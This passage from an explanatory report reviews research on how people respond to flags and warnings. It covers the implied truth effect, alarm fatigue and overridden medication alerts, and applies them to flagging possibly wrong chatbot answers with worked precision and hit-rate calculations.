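| False, without a warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without a warning | 0.530 | 0.542 |

A warning lowered a headline's rating by about 0.03, and warnings on some headlines raised the ratings of the others by about 0.01, whether those were true or false. Both effects are small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

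The second experiment used a much more visible warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. In one group, 12 of the 16 false headlines had the stamp. Another group saw these stamps as well as a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
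|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE", people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect.

Warnings therefore reduce belief in false headlines overall only if they cover enough of them:

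Break-even coverage = rise for unwarned headlines ÷ (rise for unwarned headlines + fall for warned headlines)

The break-even point works out to 26% of false headlines using the first experiment's figures and 32% using the second's, assuming that the size of each effect doesn't depend on coverage. Pennycook and colleagues point out that the rise might be smaller if people knew that most headlines go unchecked.

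### How much added trust is justified?

Pennycook and colleagues also show that a perfectly rational reader would display the effect. Their model reader starts with some belief that a headline is true, and with estimates of how likely fact-checkers are to examine it and to make a mistake. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief. A warning lowers it and the absence of a warning raises it. The same reasoning applies to a model's answers:

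Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong = e(1 − H) ÷ [e(1 − H) + (1 − e)(1 − F)]

Here e is the share of all answers that are wrong, H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. The result is lower than e whenever H exceeds F, so any flag that does better than chance justifies some extra trust in unflagged answers.

Suppose a reader thinks a headline is 50% likely to be true. Fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, judge 90% of those correctly, and put a warning on the ones they judge false. They therefore put warnings on 45% of false headlines and 5% of true ones, so a headline without a warning is 63% likely to be true. If the fact-checkers also mark the headlines they judge true, a missing mark means only that nobody has checked the headline, and the reader should still think it is 50% likely to be true.

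Participants were partly right to put extra trust in headlines without a warning. In the first experiment, 12 of the 18 headlines without a warning were true, compared with half of all headlines. In the second, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true in the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps. The harm was that participants also put extra trust in the few false headlines that had no warning.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 10% of all the answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the unflagged ones. A reader should therefore trust an unflagged answer somewhat more than an average one, but shouldn't assume it is correct.

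The justified gain shrinks quickly as the hit rate falls. In the next table, the false alarm rate stays at 15% and the bell-curve assumption is the same.

| Hit rate | AUC | Wrong answers among the unflagged | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.82 | 40 of 805 | 5.0% |
| 45% | 0.74 | 55 of 820 | 6.7% |
| 30% | 0.64 | 70 of 835 | 8.4% |
| 15% | 0.50 | 85 of 850 | 10.0% |

A reader can't tell which row applies, because the four detectors flag a broadly similar number of answers (195 in the first row and 150 in the last).

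Too much trust in unflagged answers can cancel the benefit of flags. Readers of ordinary explanations in the 2024 experiments caught 24% of errors unaided. The best detector in the table flags 60 of the 100 errors. With its help, a similar reader who rejects every flagged answer and stays equally alert to the rest would catch about 70. A reader who stops examining unflagged answers would catch 60, still far more than 24. But if the detector flagged fewer than 24 errors, the second reader would catch fewer than with no flags.

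The errors that remain are also harder to find, because signals based on repeated sampling miss errors that the model makes every time. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors vary between samples and 40 repeat, and the detector catches 54 of those that vary and 6 of those that repeat. It still catches 60% overall, but 34 of the 40 errors it misses are ones the model repeats. A reader who double-checks an unflagged wrong answer by asking the same model again would usually get the same answer.

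### Later replications and failures

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested whether labelling some headlines "AI-generated" makes unlabelled ones seem truer. In two experiments with 4,976 people, the labels lowered ratings of the labelled headlines but had no significant effect on ratings of the unlabelled ones.

For those labels, the failure to find a rise is weaker evidence than it seems. In their second experiment, the estimated rise for unlabelled headlines was too small to distinguish from zero, but it was about a third of the fall for labelled ones, the same ratio that Pennycook and colleagues found.

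The result for labels reading "false" is harder to explain away. In one group of the first experiment, every false headline had such a label, so every unlabelled headline was true. The labels lowered ratings by 0.56 points on a six-point scale, a much larger fall than in the 2020 accuracy experiment, yet the unlabelled true headlines did not gain significantly. (Participants may not have realized that the labels covered every false headline.)

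Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, did find a rise, using images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events shown had happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other, and the two wordings had almost the same effect.

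The next table puts the three results on a common scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence intervals for the last column.

| | Change for labelled items | Change for unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|
| "Disputed" tags on headlines, first 2020 experiment | −0.032 | +0.011 (0.005 to 0.018) |
| "AI-generated" labels on headlines, second 2024 experiment | −0.022 | +0.008 (−0.008 to 0.022) |
| Labels on AI images | −0.09 | +0.019 (0.006 to 0.031) |

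The three estimates are compatible with a small effect of about 0.01 to 0.02. For error detection, the main question is whether the added trust goes to items that deserve it. In the image study, the rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the first was statistically significant. But the difference between the two was not significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle the question.

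Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested labels that identified images as AI-generated but didn't indicate whether the accompanying claims were true. The 1,354 survey participants judged true and false news claims, either of which could be illustrated with a human-made or AI-generated image. With labels, people correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims shown with AI images, up from 82.1%. But they also believed fewer true claims with labelled images and more false claims with unlabelled, human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with an implied AUC of about 0.61 compared with 0.63 without labels.

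People relied on the labels in this way despite doubts about them. In a group where every label was correct, 67.3% of participants said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there were none. The question itself may have suggested this to them. In another group, some AI images had no label. Participants in that group were more likely than those who saw correct labels to believe false claims illustrated with AI images.

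### Evidence from AI fact-checks and chatbot answers

None of these experiments put flags on a chatbot's own answers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) came closer by using a chatbot as the fact-checker. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline.

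| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT labeled 90% of false headlines and 20% of true headlines as false, but seeing its verdicts did not make people better at telling the two apart. Belief in the four true headlines it labeled false fell by 12.75 percentage points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points.

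That rise resembles the implied truth effect, and the model above helps to explain it. Of the 15 headlines with an "unsure" verdict, 13 were true, so the verdict was a sign that a headline was probably true. Readers who noticed that ChatGPT readily labeled headlines false could have taken "unsure" as mild support. But the result rests on only two headlines, and an "unsure" verdict is a visible message with its own wording, whereas an unflagged answer has no message. ChatGPT 3.5 is also far weaker than current models.

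The earlier medical experiment, which placed hedges at random, is a rough test of whether a missing hedge makes a chatbot-style answer seem truer. If it does, people who saw hedges on half of the answers should have rejected fewer of the unhedged ones than people who saw no hedges. People who saw first-person hedges instead rejected more of the unhedged wrong answers, the opposite of an implied truth effect. People who saw impersonal hedges rejected about as many unhedged wrong answers as the group without hedges, but fewer unhedged right answers. The experiment had only eight questions, so these differences could be due to chance.

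### Remedies for unflagged text

The evidence is strongest for marking checked content as well as errors. In the second headline experiment, this cut the proportion of people willing to share an unstamped false headline from 36.2% to 26.9%. However, it also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines (35.2%, compared with 40.9% when there were no stamps at all). DeVerna and colleagues provide indirect support, finding that fact-checks written by people improved participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 percentage points, mostly by raising belief in the true ones.

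This remedy depends on the positive marks being right, as they all were in the headline experiment. A confidence signal can't guarantee that. If a program put a green mark on all 805 unflagged answers in the example, 40 wrong answers would carry one, including most of the errors that the model repeats with confidence. A positive mark is safer when it comes from a separate check, such as a search that found a reliable source. (In the car study, where colors showed token probabilities, marking the likelier numbers in green as well as the doubtful ones in red made little difference.)

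A developer could also label some answers "not checked". This suits search-based checks, which sometimes find no usable source, better than token probabilities, which score every answer. The headline experiment tested something similar. In its instructions, the group with both stamps read that unstamped headlines were unchecked. Even so, 16.0% of that group thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps. A visible "not checked" label might reduce this misunderstanding further, but none of these experiments tried one. ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts are a reason to keep the label short, since they often began by conceding that the headline was possible.

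There is the least evidence for stating how many errors the flags miss. In the second headline experiment, the implied truth effect appeared even though participants read that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Every group read this, so the experiment can't show whether it made the effect smaller. In *Iffy-Or-Not*, Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) told 18 users of a browser extension that its detection of faulty arguments was 84% accurate. They raise the implied truth effect as a possible problem but did not measure it.

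An accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors the flags miss. For the detector in the 1,000-answer example, a developer could say that it misses four in ten errors or that one in 20 unflagged answers is wrong. Both statements are true, but the first sounds much more alarming.

The second is more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust an answer, but it holds only for questions like those in the developer's test. If a user asked harder questions and the model got 30% of them wrong, the same hit and false alarm rates would leave about 17% of unflagged answers wrong.

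## How many false alarms can readers take before they ignore the flags?

Flags become less reliable as a model gets better, even if the detector stays the same. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 60 of the detector's 195 flags are right, or 31%. This share is called precision:

Precision = e × H ÷ [e × H + (1 − e) × F]

As before, e is the share of wrong answers, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate.

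Suppose a new version of the model gets only 20 answers wrong. The detector now flags 12 of them, along with 147 of the 980 correct answers, and precision falls to 7.5%. A reader who checks every flag finds one error in about 13 checks, compared with one in about three before.

The next table shows what is needed for half of the flags to be right. The last two columns assume the hit rate stays at 60%, and the AUC uses the same bell-curve assumption as before.

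| Wrong answers | Precision with this detector | False alarm rate needed for 50% precision | AUC needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 6.7% | 0.89 |
| 5% | 17% | 3.2% | 0.93 |
| 2% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 0.96 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.97 |

The detector in the example has an AUC of 0.82, so a better model needs a much better detector to keep its flags equally reliable. The detector may have to be better still, because the remaining errors are probably harder to detect. But readers also need the flags less, since only 8 of the 841 unflagged answers are wrong.

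### When ignoring a flag makes sense

A flag can be worth checking even if it is usually false:

Lowest precision worth checking = cost of a check ÷ loss avoided by catching an error

If a check takes two minutes and a missed error wastes an hour of work, checking saves time overall when precision is above about 3%. If a missed error wastes only ten minutes, precision has to be above 20%.

A reader who can't check a flagged answer has to either accept or reject it. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, it makes sense to reject flagged answers only when precision is above 50%.

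Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond in both situations. Their participants, mostly students, worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm marked containers that might be faulty. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Only the share of faulty containers varied, from about 5% to 82%, which gave precisions from 10% to 90%. Participants practiced with feedback and then learned the alarm's actual record. They also did arithmetic, and earned money for both tasks.

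| Experiment | People | Time to check an alarm | Response when 10% of alarms were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | Ignored about 84% of alarms by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Checked nearly all alarms |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Checking was the most common response |
| 4 | 60 | Same check as in experiment 2, but with a third task | Ignored most alarms |

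The first experiment shows the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm that is often false. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least nine in ten alarms. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all of them. Almost everyone complied when precision was 70% or more.

When people could check, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the second experiment, people made the right decision on 98% of alarms when precision was 10%, but on 87% when it was 90%, because they often trusted the more reliable alarms without checking. Checking left less time for the arithmetic. The fourth experiment added another task, and three of the 12 people in the 10% group ignored more than 90% of alarms, though people still usually checked when precision was 30%.

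These results suggest that readers will tolerate many false flags if they can settle each one in seconds and aren't too busy. Checking a chatbot's claim usually takes longer than 14 seconds, and the answer is rarely as clear as the perfectly reliable reading in these experiments.

#### Responding to a share of the alarms

People who can't check whether an alarm is true often respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to that percentage, and the rest mostly responded to all alarms or none.

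Readers who match their rejection rate to the detector's precision miss most of the errors it flags. If 60 of 195 flagged answers are wrong, a reader who rejects 31% of the flagged answers without knowing which are wrong catches about 18 errors. When precision falls to 7.5%, the same strategy catches about one of 12.

Manzey and colleagues also found that average response rates were close to the alarm's precision, but few individuals responded at that rate. Some ignored nearly every alarm, while others responded more often than the precision would predict. When half of the alarms were right, for example, people with a mixed strategy, who answered some alarms and ignored others, responded to 66%. An average override rate can therefore hide a group of users who have stopped looking at flags.

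Some people keep responding to warnings that carry no information. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students only partly adjusted their responses to how valid a warning was. They had particular trouble ignoring an invalid warning when it was built into the display they were judging. A colored highlight inside a chatbot's answer is also part of what the reader is judging, so a poor signal might mislead readers for some time before they learn to ignore it.

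### False alarms and trust in silence

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance (acting on a warning) from reliance (trusting that all is well when there is no warning). In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms can reduce both compliance and reliance. They had 32 students keep a moving target centered with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm. Another had an alarm that sounded for all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, so only 56% of its alarms were correct.

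People with this alarm were worse at detecting failures than people without it. Their scores imply an AUC of about 0.93, compared with 0.98. They also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge instead of relying on the alarm. They didn't need to watch it, because this alarm never missed a failure. Each group had only eight people, but the result shows that even an alarm that is usually right can do harm when people can do the task well themselves.

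Manzey and colleagues found no such loss of trust in silence. In their first experiment, people almost never intervened without an alarm as long as silence was right at least 86% of the time, no matter how many false alarms they had seen. The difference may arise because Dixon and colleagues' participants could always see the gauge, while Manzey's had nothing else to look at. Chatbot readers can see the unflagged text, so frequent false flags might make them examine it more closely. This would reduce the implied truth effect, but readers would lose the time that flags are supposed to save.

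#### Rare errors are easier to miss

Low precision can also make checking less effective. In visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reader who has just dismissed a dozen false flags may therefore overlook a real error in the next flagged answer.

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments with 125 people in total. When the researchers asked people to pick the item most similar to a target every time, whether or not a target was present, the low-prevalence effect shrank greatly. A chatbot could ask readers to find the most doubtful claim in an answer, though that differs from searching a picture.

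### Overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have years of experience with flags that are often false. Their prescribing software alerts the doctor when, for example, a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

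Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) compared types of alert in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In the individual studies they list, evaluators judged 83–100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, compared with 0–84% for drug interaction alerts. Such wide ranges probably reflect different standards as well as different alerts. An appropriate override doesn't always mean a false alarm, because a doctor may agree that two drugs interact and decide to monitor the patient.

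Removing unimportant alerts helps only partly. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 primary care drug interaction alerts that had been screened to reduce clinically unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40% of them. Evaluators examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. If this sample were typical, about 19% of all alerts would have been wrongly overridden.

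#### Fatigue or good judgment?

Doctors who override many alerts may still be paying attention to them. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined how to measure alert fatigue and only three reported inappropriate overrides. They argue that fatigue would raise override rates for all types of alert, whereas a high rate for one type may mean that doctors misjudge it or that it is poorly designed. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

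*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that prescribers accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had a record of taking such a drug before, and the published counts imply that they accepted 96% when there was no such record. Most overrides may therefore have reflected knowledge of the patient rather than inattention.

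Acceptance also showed no clear decline, staying between 60% and 66% each year from 2020 to 2024. Some fatigue is still possible, because the average alert count was slightly higher for overridden alerts (2.23) than for accepted ones (2.01). *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes stronger signs of fatigue among British nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But busier shifts might also explain this, and the nurses rated their own vigilance.

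### Disclaimers and flags on AI output

No published experiment seems to have varied the precision of flags on a language model's answers, or followed readers long enough to see whether they stop responding to them. The closest evidence is about general disclaimers and AI code review.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short advisory texts about finance, medicine and AI that had a disclaimer at the top, at the bottom or not at all. For the AI texts, people rated the influence of a top-banner disclaimer at 3.11 out of 5. Todkar compares this with 3.12 for texts without a disclaimer and interprets the result as a sign that people overlook familiar banners.

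This is weak evidence. People who saw no disclaimer still had to rate its influence, so it is unclear what the scale measured. The 3.12 also matches the average for all three subjects, so the comparison may not be limited to AI texts. Across all subjects, top banners scored 3.26, and placement had no statistically significant effect. Each person saw about ten texts in one session, too few to show how people respond after months of use.

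People might ignore disclaimers but still notice selective flags. A disclaimer on every answer has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, so it gives no information about which answers are wrong. A reader who stops noticing selective flags loses information about particular answers, rather than only a general reminder to be careful. But selective flags become more like a disclaimer when a detector flags a large share of answers and most of the flags are false.

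Code review comes closer to selective flagging. In *ConceptRM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a company where an AI agent comments on possible problems in programmers' changes. Programmers can accept, reject or ignore each comment. The researchers report that many comments in such systems are false or trivial, and that programmers under time pressure ignore most comments, including some they should accept. They didn't measure whether false comments caused this.

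They use a second model to remove poor comments before programmers see them. When training it, they treated ignored comments as ambiguous, since a programmer may ignore a comment because it is wrong or for lack of time to read it. The share of good comments removed by mistake was up to 75.5% lower than with simple training on the raw feedback. They did not test whether programmers paid more attention to the comments that remained.

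### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy for false alarms is a higher threshold, but it can remove nearly all the useful flags. The table shows how two remedies affect the detector with an AUC of 0.82.

| Per 1,000 answers | 100 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 60 errors caught, 135 false flags | 12 errors caught, 147 false flags |
| Only the 50 most doubtful answers flagged | 26 caught, 24 false | 7 caught, 43 false |
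| Threshold raised until half of flags are right | 29 caught, 29 false | 0.4 caught, 0.4 false |

If there are 100 wrong answers, a detector with 50% precision misses 71 of them instead of 40. If there are 20, the detector would catch about one error in every 2,500 answers, so there would be little point in running it.

A **fixed budget of flags** limits how many flags readers have to check but doesn't guarantee any level of precision. With 20 wrong answers, it misses 13 instead of 8 but cuts the number of false flags by more than two thirds. If the model starts making more errors, the number of flags stays the same, so most of the additional errors go unmarked.

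**Ranking**, as in U-Lens, keeps all the flags and lets readers decide how far down the list to go. If there were 20 wrong answers, they would include two or three of the ten most doubtful answers and about one in 16 of the other flagged answers. A reader who stopped after ten would miss 17 or 18 errors but spend very little time. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that alarms with several levels of likelihood improve decisions when people have no other information.

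In the cardiology audit described earlier, keeping only the items flagged in all four arms would have raised precision from 37% to 56% (counting each distinct item once), but would have missed 28 of the 59 confirmed hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* also shows that items flagged in two arms were no more likely to be hallucinations than items flagged in one.

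Another way to remove isolated false alarms is to wait until a signal persists. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested this with probes that score a response token by token and sound an alarm only after 16 or 64 doubtful tokens in a row. With false alarms held at 5%, waiting for a run allowed a lower threshold, which marked more tokens as doubtful, but the first alarm came no earlier.

Attaching evidence to each flag reduces the time readers spend on false alarms. It removes no flags, so it adds no missed errors as long as readers keep checking. At two minutes per check, a reader spends 6.5 minutes for each error found when there are 100 wrong answers, and 26.5 minutes when there are 20. If a quotation from a reliable source beside each flag cut the check to 30 seconds, the 26.5 minutes would fall to about 6.6.

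This assumes that every check exposes the error. If readers missed one in four, as they did with U-Lens, they would find 9 of the 12 flagged errors. Wrong or irrelevant evidence could lower that number further by leading readers to dismiss correct flags.
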